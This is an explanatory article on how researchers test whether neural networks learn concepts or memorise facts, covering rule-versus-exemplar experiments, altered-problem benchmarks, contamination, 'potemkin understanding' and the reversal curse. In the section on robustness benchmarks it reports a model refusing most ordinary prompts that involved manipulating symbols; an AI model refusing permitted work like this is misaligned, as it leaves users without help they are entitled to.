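# Do neural networks learn concepts or memorise facts? How researchers test for conceptual generalisation and transfer

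## Concepts, memorised facts and what separates them

In machine learning, generalisation means behaving correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Memorisation means storing particular training items or facts so they can be reproduced. Researchers who study neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, want to know how much of a network's success comes from each, and especially whether it has acquired concepts and rules that cover new cases. This is hard to judge from a language model's output alone, because these models train on so much text. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an article from Google Research, raises the concern that a model with a seemingly rich understanding of the world may just be repeating memorised scraps of that text.

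### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, which predict what comes next in a text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the process by following a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The model converts the token into a list of numbers. At first the list depends only on the token and its position, so "bank" starts out the same in a text about loans as in one about fishing. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers by adding to them. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones.

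Inside each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. If "mud" and "fish" occur before "bank", heads can copy that information over, and the activations for "bank" shift towards the riverbank meaning. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on one position at a time, combining this information and adding associated information. Once the activations strongly indicate the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP can add "in San Francisco". Many researchers think of a property like this as a direction in the space of possible activations, and they call a direction that responds to a recognisable property a feature.

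The weights, billions of adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, determine what the heads and MLPs do. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The weights end up holding whatever helped with prediction, such as the statistics of common word pairs, a famous speech word for word, and possibly a procedure for addition, because nobody enters facts or rules by hand. After training, the weights stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (in-context learning).

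Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but give different outputs on new inputs. The kind of solution a learner tends to settle on is its inductive bias. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a researcher's overview, describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image-recognition networks could also memorise random labels for the same pictures. Classical learning theory does not guarantee that a learner with so much capacity will generalise, yet these networks do. One explanation in the overview is that structure shared by many examples receives more frequent and consistent updates than an isolated fact, so the network tends to learn it faster. Storing exceptions may even help, because a network that stores the penguin separately need not distort what it has learned about other birds. Evidence that a model has memorised a great deal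 is therefore not enough to show that it has learned no rules.

### From recitation to reasoning

For an image classifier, the line between learning a concept and memorising a fact can be sharp. If an experimenter gives a picture a random label, the network can only get that label right by storing it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that language models do many things that fall in between. At one end is verbatim recitation, which researchers detect by, for example, giving a model 64 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 48 exactly. At the other end is reasoning about new cases, such as working in an invented language whose rules appear only in the prompt.

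The fact that Paris is the capital of France falls between a concept and a memorised string of words. It doesn't follow from any general principle, so a model has to have stored it. But a model that has the fact can use it in a sentence that never occurred in training, or to answer an oddly phrased question, so the stored item isn't a particular string of words. Arithmetic is also a middle case, but for a different reason. The answer to 47 + 38 follows from a rule, but a model may have stored many sums, and it may have memorised the rule itself in training.

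Merullo and colleagues tested this range by editing the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They removed components of the weights that had little effect on the model's error when averaged over a large sample of text. They reasoned that components used for many inputs would affect this average strongly, while those that store a single passage would barely affect it. They then measured how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept.

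| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

The most useful comparison is between the two rows on factual questions. Performance hardly drops when the model is given the source text, so the edit mainly damages retrieval from the weights and largely spares reading and answering. Arithmetic suffers more than factual recall, which is more surprising, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums or computes them with weights that serve little else. The table ranks tasks by how fragile they are under one kind of edit, which is not quite the same as how abstract they are.

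A useful model has to learn rules and memorise facts at the same time. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) illustrate this with English verbs such as "jumped", which follows a rule, and "went", which does not. In their mathematical model, each training example receives its label from a fixed rule with probability 1 − ε and from a coin flip with probability ε. The coin-flip labels represent facts. Farné et al. measure the learner's error on new inputs that follow the rule (generalisation error) and on the coin-flip examples it has already seen (memorisation error). They show that a learner with enough spare capacity can both recover the rule and store the exceptions, though this proves nothing about language models. They also point out that the learner cannot distinguish a fact from a labelling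 mistake, and that only an evaluator with a record of which is which can do so.

### What a concept representation does

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by focusing on what concepts do. They separate the cases that fall under them from those that don't, and they make certain tasks possible. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that are new to her. She has it in part if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

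A concept representation is an internal state by which a model treats many different manifestations of one thing, property or relation as the same. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a model may encounter as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an orange bridge in a photograph, or under its name in any of hundreds of languages. They discuss 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues, who found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the bridge across wordings, languages and images. To count as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it also had to activate most strongly for that bridge alone, since otherwise it might have been a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks.

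### A store of cases can also handle new inputs

If a model gives the right opposite for a word whose opposite never appeared in its training data, it cannot be using a plain look-up table. As Yetman (2025) remarks in *Representation in large language models*, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. The model may have an abstract concept of opposites, or it may be an exemplar model, which stores individual cases and handles new ones by their similarity to the stored ones, with no separate abstract rule.

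Psychologists developed the idea to explain how people categorise things. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) explain in *Exemplars in Disguise* that, on this account, people judge a robin more bird-like than a chicken because it resembles more of the birds they have stored in memory, without using a general idea of a bird. A standard version compares a new item with every stored case, adds up the similarities for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Such a system can give correct answers for items it has never encountered. Yetman describes an English-to-French translator that knows "kitten" but not "kitty". Given "kitty", it matches the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with those in "kitten" and correctly produces *chaton*.

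To test whether a learner uses a rule or compares new cases with stored exemplars, an experimenter needs a case where the two methods predict different answers. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built one from coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Both kinds of learner answer "dax", because only colour distinguishes the two examples. The experimenters then add a purple circle, labelled "fep", to the training examples. A learner with the rule "green means dax" has no reason to change its answer. An exemplar learner becomes undecided, since the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. The drop in accuracy after the extra example therefore measures how far a learner depends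 on exemplars. In a simple two-dimensional version, the neural networks fell between a purely rule-like statistical model and a purely similarity-based one. Across their experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues judged standard networks to be exemplar-based.

Language models show some of the same behaviour. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-J, an older model with public training data, preferred nouns in *-ness* or *-ity* for invented adjectives such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They compared its choices with those of a rule learner and an exemplar model fitted to the same training data. Both matched GPT-J equally well on regular endings such as *-ish*, so those cases could not show which explained its behaviour better. On the variable ending *-ous*, the best exemplar model agreed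 with GPT-J 70% of the time and the best rule learner 66%. On *-ive*, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

Those margins are small, and Hofmann and colleagues rely more on their finding that GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were frequent in its training data, even for endings where one rule would cover every word. A rule alone would not produce this frequency effect, but a network that held a rule and also stored common words could. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the network using only rules than against it using rules at all. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reported that people generalised a grammatical pattern by its form, while language models, to the extent that they went beyond their training data, relied on similarity of meaning.

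*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can do more than generalise by similarity, using a task on which similarity must fail. The model is given a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. If the withheld pattern is 101, whose outcome is 0, its nearest neighbours are 001, 111 and 100, which all have outcome 1. Of the other four patterns, three differ from 101 in two places and have outcome 0, and one differs in all three places and has outcome 1. If a similarity vote gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to patterns at distance one, two and three, the wrong answer gets 3w₁ + w₃ and the right answer gets 3w₂. The right answer therefore can't win as long as nearer patterns count at least as much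 as farther ones.

A two-layer transformer nevertheless recovered the missing outcome in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first. It had only indirect evidence, because a wrong guess about the hidden pattern spoils later predictions, which training does score. Gray's result refutes the claim that transformers can only compare new inputs with old ones. It does not show what a large language model does with ordinary text, where researchers cannot control the neighbours so precisely.

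Some researchers also doubt that concepts and memorised facts can be cleanly separated. Yetman argues that a system which sorts words by letter pairs already has learned representations of those pairs, so retrieval by similarity is one way of using representations rather than an alternative to having them. Houghton and Kapatsinski go further, arguing that because a network spreads what it has learned about a word over many weights, what is specific to "give" may not be separable from what "give" shares with "sell". Their simulations also show that a learner that only memorises can easily be mistaken for one that abstracts.

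### Four claims about hot and cold

"The model has the concept of an antonym" can mean several things, and different experiments provide evidence about each. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied antonyms, among other relations, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. A typical prompt gives the pairs hot → cold and big → small, then "clean", and the model should continue with "dirty".

The weakest claim is that information about the relation is present in the activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to tell from the activations alone whether a prompt is about, for example, antonyms or synonyms. If the probe succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the activations carry the information. In the terms Yetman borrows from information theory, the mutual information I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is above zero, where H(X) is the average surprise at the value of X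 and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. This is a weak requirement because something can carry information that plays no part in how it is used. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but people don't use that information to navigate.

To test the further claim that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene in the model's processing. In activation patching, Opiełka and colleagues run the model on intact prompts and save the output of an attention head, averaged over many runs. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?), replacing that head's output with the saved average. If the probability of "dirty" rises, the head helps to produce the answer. In a related intervention called steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations and checks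 whether the output moves towards antonyms.

A head could pass that test and still handle only one style of question. Invariance means that the internal state stays the same when the wording, language or question format changes but the relation does not. Opiełka and colleagues presented seven relations in open-ended English, in open-ended French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. Using representational similarity analysis (RSA), they computed how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then compared the results with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The highest-scoring heads were mostly different from those identified by patching. In each of the four models, the two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads. So a model can contain a format-independent representation of "antonym" and still produce its answers mainly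 by other means.

A final claim is that the concept transfers to new tasks. A model that completes hot → cold may not notice that two witnesses contradict each other when one calls the soup hot and the other calls it cold. Researchers test transfer by altering problems so that a remembered answer no longer fits, or by fine-tuning a model on one task and measuring it on another that needs the same concept. These tests don't require access to the model's activations, so they are the easiest to run on commercial models. However, the exemplar explanation is also hardest to rule out with these tests, because a task that looks new to the experimenter may closely resemble examples in the training data.

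## Prompt tests: altered problems and consistent use of a concept

In an altered-problem test, the experimenter takes a problem that a model already solves and changes either the names or numbers in it or the rule itself. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that has only stored answers should fail on both kinds of change. A model that has learned a procedure that works only in base 10 should handle new numbers but fail in base 9.

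### New numbers and new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven tasks, each in a standard and an altered version. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. Misunderstanding the instruction can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4 could give the next number after a given one in base 9 90% of the time. It did better in base 16, which is common in computing, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10 but rare, and this suggests that it relied on memory of its training data. But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised the base-9 score to 88.4%, which would be surprising if GPT-4 had no general procedure for addition. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

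*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the details but keeping the rules. Changing names lowered accuracy a little, changing numbers lowered it more, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five and gave the total as 185 instead of 190. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, with the largest drop in Phi-3-mini, a small model.

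Those results are out of date. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 questions and found that distracting material around the problem caused accuracy to collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and some smaller open models lost about half. These smaller models mostly handled reworded problems but failed when the text was scrambled or laid out visually, so their drop partly reflects how well they read mangled text. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and refusals are weak evidence about mathematical ability.

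Averages can hide failures on particular problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 solved on every attempt in its original wording but on only 60% of attempts after a rephrasing. Because this case was hand-picked, it shows that such failures still happen but not how often. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a more systematic comparison, in which models had to predict the output of computer programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original programs. After alterations, GPT-5.2 fell by 19.5 on the paper's robustness measure, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. But Gemini 3 Pro was not robust to altered inputs that made a program crash, naming the correct error only 49% of the time.

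The gaps are much wider when the rules are unfamiliar. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on the theory of computation, the study of abstract machines. All three answered every factual question correctly and solved 84–90% of familiar construction tasks, but only 21–59% of structurally similar new ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, in which programs are written as dialogue in a play. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in the obscure languages, even with documentation in the prompt and several chances to correct errors.

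A model may have the concepts behind these programs and still fail to write them, because the inventors of such languages made them awkward on purpose. Similarly, a person who knows what a factorial is may be unable to write a program to compute one in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. These languages make the task harder as well as less familiar. Base 9 does the same to a lesser degree, because its sums have slightly more digits on average.

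A model may also fail on a changed rule because it can't follow the new rule or because the old meaning of a symbol interferes. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) has a design that can separate these causes. One condition gives familiar programming keywords new meanings, and another keeps the rules but replaces the keywords with new symbols that have no old meaning to interfere.

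There is some evidence that prior learning interferes with following altered rules. In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), three frontier models persistently failed to follow prompts that redefined standard logic operators, though the test had only 30 tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that the score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 75% to 41% when the premises contradicted what it had learned about the world. By contrast, *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave logical operators new names and found that models applied them as accurately as the familiar ones, provided they had enough room to write out their reasoning. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that some failures on altered rules come from a strong habit rather than an inability to apply a rule.

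### When the test is in the training data

Benchmarks are usually public, and language models train on public text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two resulting problems. In test-data contamination, the model has trained on the test questions or near copies of them, so it can answer from memory. In task contamination, it has trained on many questions of the same type. A model trained on three school word problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, but a model trained on 10,000 may solve the next one mostly by recognising a familiar pattern.

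Researchers can look for leaked questions without access to the training data. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong answer doesn't follow from the question, so a match suggests that the model has seen the item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reproduced the hidden option more often on three existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. Models can guess some options from the pattern of the others, so the difference between benchmarks is better evidence of leakage than any single rate.

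*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of memorised text in four small models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. Their contamination scores on MATH ranged from 26% to 71%, while a comparison model scored 15%. The signs of memorisation on GSM8K disappeared in a version that kept the wording and redefined only the arithmetic operators.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on data containing a known number of copies of the MATH test set. Even a single copy lowered the error on that test set below the estimated minimum for training on clean data. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot, so the number of copies needed for this effect may be different in full-scale models.

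Leakage makes the results of an altered-problem test hard to interpret in both directions. Suppose a model can solve 80% of fresh questions but has memorised enough published ones to score 95% on the benchmark. Its score will drop 15 points on the altered version because memorisation inflated the original score, not because the alteration affected its reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw hints of this when 21 of their 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants.

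The opposite error is to conclude that a model has learned a general rule because its accuracy no longer drops on altered problems. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, so anyone can generate thousands of practice questions from them. Newer models may be robust to changed numbers and irrelevant remarks partly because they have trained on such problems. Rewording the questions does not fully rule out contamination either. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) simulates leaks with paraphrased GSM8K questions that keep the numbers and answers, which a search for exact copies would miss.

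### Defining a concept and using it

Prompt tests can also check whether a model's answers about one concept are consistent. Someone who understands what a haiku is can normally define it, recognise one and write one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam is enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

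The formal version of the argument starts with all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Let c be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that if f belongs to H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c. So a person who interprets every string in S correctly has understood the concept.

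The inference fails if models can have interpretations outside H, because one of those might agree with c on every question in S and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

The test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first had to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

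They also tested self-consistency, which doesn't need an answer key. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept such as a slant rhyme, then judges in a separate conversation whether it fits the concept. In a broader version, a model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes five related questions, answers them and grades its answers. It also grades versions into which it has inserted an error, because a model that marked every answer correct would otherwise look consistent.

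| Task | Published score | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues report 2 × (1 − accuracy) on tasks where guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. Critics object that this inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret, and a reader could indeed take 0.55 to mean that 55% of the answers were wrong, when the figure is 27.5%. Halving a score gives the error rate only for these tasks, because the generation and editing scores are already ordinary error rates.

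A more serious objection is that the argument assumes a person who can define a concept can also use it, yet some students memorise a definition for an exam and can't apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They rely instead on selected examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of these are striking, as when GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't. But without human scores, it is hard to tell how unusual an error rate of 28% is. When they made the entrance test stricter by requiring correct classifications as well as a definition, later performance improved only modestly.

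People can also have the opposite gap. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts language models with skilled craftsmen who do a job well but can't explain how. Models tend to explain fluently whether or not they have the skill, a pattern that *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) also describes. If both gaps are real, a model's good definition of a concept is only weak evidence that it can use the concept, and a person's bad definition is only weak evidence that they can't.

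In the generation task, a model can understand a concept and still break one of the prompt's other conditions. A prompt might ask for an example of a literary technique that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity", or for a game in which no two payoffs are equal. Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 made no errors in generating examples of psychological biases. These figures are also noisy, because each model gave only one response per concept.

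The self-consistency results avoid the problem of comparing models with humans, since a model that contradicts itself has made a mistake by any standard. Mancoridis and colleagues call the score from having a model grade its own answers a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and cases where both are wrong may go unnoticed. The score seems to be a lower bound on errors, but it's less clear that it is one on misunderstandings, because an arithmetic slip counts the same as a confused concept.

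Models trained to reason at length did much better at judging their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini gave inconsistent answers in about 2% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. Yet o3-mini scored worse than GPT-4o at grading its own answers, and the paper doesn't explain why. Inconsistency also isn't always about concepts. In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned "A is B" from its training data may be unable to supply "B is A".

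All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may well be lower now. The closest evidence on newer systems comes from a different test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's circumstances and rights, and scored how well they understood each situation and how well they reasoned about what it allowed the person to do. Every model did worse on the reasoning, by 24% on average. The gap was 28–37% for the four weakest models and 5% for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol. The two scores measure different abilities, and the reasoning may just be harder, but the trend suggests that the gap between describing a concept and applying it shrinks as models improve.

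### Solving problems that had no known answer

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether a model is only reciting, because they have no published solutions to memorise. AI systems repeatedly solved such problems in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

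Matrix multiplication is an especially clear case. Mathematicians use an exponent to describe how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Its value was an open question, and many researchers expected it to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an AI-generated proof established that it is 9/4. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong, much as GPT-4 was when it defaulted to base 10.

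So reciting a stored answer cannot explain these results, but it is harder to say where the ideas came from. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even a borrowed method would leave most of a proof to construct, but the dispute shows that ideas for a solution could leak while a problem is still unsolved.

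The proofs also don't show how a model represents the mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. A large search over combinations of known techniques, with a proof checker to reject failures, might make a lot of progress without any one agent understanding the problem deeply. But in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, thinks the AI proof of it rests on a completely new construction. This is evidence that the proof is original, but it doesn't show what internal states produced it.

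For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These findings are compatible. Persistence may work so well in mathematics because a proof checker rejects a bad argument at once, while nothing comparable exists for a dull research question. Nobody has shown that this is the explanation. Applying an old idea to a new case is a form of generalisation rather than recitation, so Epoch's result counts against the models' originality and judgement more than against their having concepts.

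### Why the same answers can come from different mechanisms

A model that gets every two-digit sum in base 10 right could be adding columns and carrying, or it could be looking up answers in a table of 8,100 entries, one for each sum (counting 12 + 34 and 34 + 12 separately). A model that relied on the table would fail on longer sums. But even if the model got those right, we wouldn't know which procedure it uses, because there is more than one correct way to add.

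In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, models were equally accurate with new and familiar operators, but the length of their responses suggested that they approached the two tasks very differently. Response length is only a hint, and the reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer.

By the keystone argument, a finite set of questions can single out the correct interpretation only if we already know which wrong interpretations are possible. For people, long experience of students' mistakes gives us a rough idea of H. We have no such list for language models, and for any finite test, some wrong function agrees with c on every question. Asking more questions rules out some of these functions but never all. To narrow the possibilities further, a researcher has to control what the model learns from or examine what it computes.

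## Fine-tuning language models on narrow data and testing what carries over

Fine-tuning lets an experimenter control what a model learns after pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. The experimenter writes a dataset about something the model cannot have met before, such as an invented film director, trains the model on it, and then asks a kind of question that the dataset never contained. If the model could only guess at those questions before fine-tuning, any improvement must come from the new data. The design rules out earlier exposure to the new material, but the model might still use concepts from pretraining to make sense of it.

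### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed that film. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts always had the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and others always had the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is..."). Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new ones. Other facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

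| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

GPT-3 could often answer reworded questions, so it had stored more than strings of words. But it had apparently learned nothing in the reverse direction, because when given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help.

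The last column suggests that GPT-3 could infer "B is A" from "A is B". But that version of the test is very easy, because the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to copy it.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in pretraining. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models, which had no training to avoid such questions, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

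The likely cause is how training adjusts the weights. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it need not make A more probable after B, which is what the reverse question depends on. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama's, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%, and a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues changed the data instead in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

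Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison between facts in the weights and facts in the prompt. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire celebrity dataset in its prompt, so it had to find the relevant fact among thousands of sentences. It still scored close to 100% on the reversals. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question.

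They also built a more realistic body of knowledge, with 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. A training document might state that "gruds" are a type of "abmes", and the model would be tested on whether abmes include gruds. Here fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals, though fewer than putting the documents in the prompt. The model may have inferred some answers from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings could guess that eagles are birds, even if it cannot reverse "birds include eagles".

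Their remedy was to prompt a model with the training data, have it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and add these to the fine-tuning data. This raised performance on most of the tests, sometimes above the level the model reached with all the training data in its prompt. It works because the model can already draw the inferences. So when a fact fails to transfer after fine-tuning, the model may well have the concept it needs but not apply it to what is in its weights.

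### Inferring what no training example states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that fine-tuned models can also make inferences that go well beyond any single example. In one experiment, they gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known places (for example, 16,900 km from Sydney). One distance places the city on a circle around the known place, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually settles which is right. The known places were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't pick the nearest one, and the distances contained noise, so it couldn't match them to exact figures from pretraining.

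When Treutlein and colleagues asked what a label stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained no distances, and the models could not write out their reasoning. To check whether the models were just naming famous cities, the researchers asked the same questions about the other labels, and the models gave the original label's correct answer less often.

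Memorised distances alone don't explain this, because no memorised statement links the label to Paris. The model more likely inferred the city during fine-tuning than worked it out from many recalled distances when asked, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it had up to 200 of the statements in its prompt.

This seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues, who found that models generalise better from their prompts than from fine-tuning, but the tasks differ. Reversing a fact takes one inference from one sentence, while locating a city requires combining many noisy measurements, which fine-tuning may be well suited to. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and didn't try to help the models learn from the prompt. GPT-4 was better at learning from the prompt in their preliminary tests.

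In another experiment, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, it might train on a function with a random name that turns 5 into 19 and 30 into 44. Afterwards it could often write the definition, x + 14, and it could find the input for a given output, although it had only trained in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoids the reversal curse here because it already knows from pretraining how to invert simple functions once it has identified them, whereas the link between an invented name and an invented film is arbitrary.

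The results were uneven. Models struggled with functions that both multiplied and added, and they beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to combine two functions. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair better than the baseline did, but still poorly.

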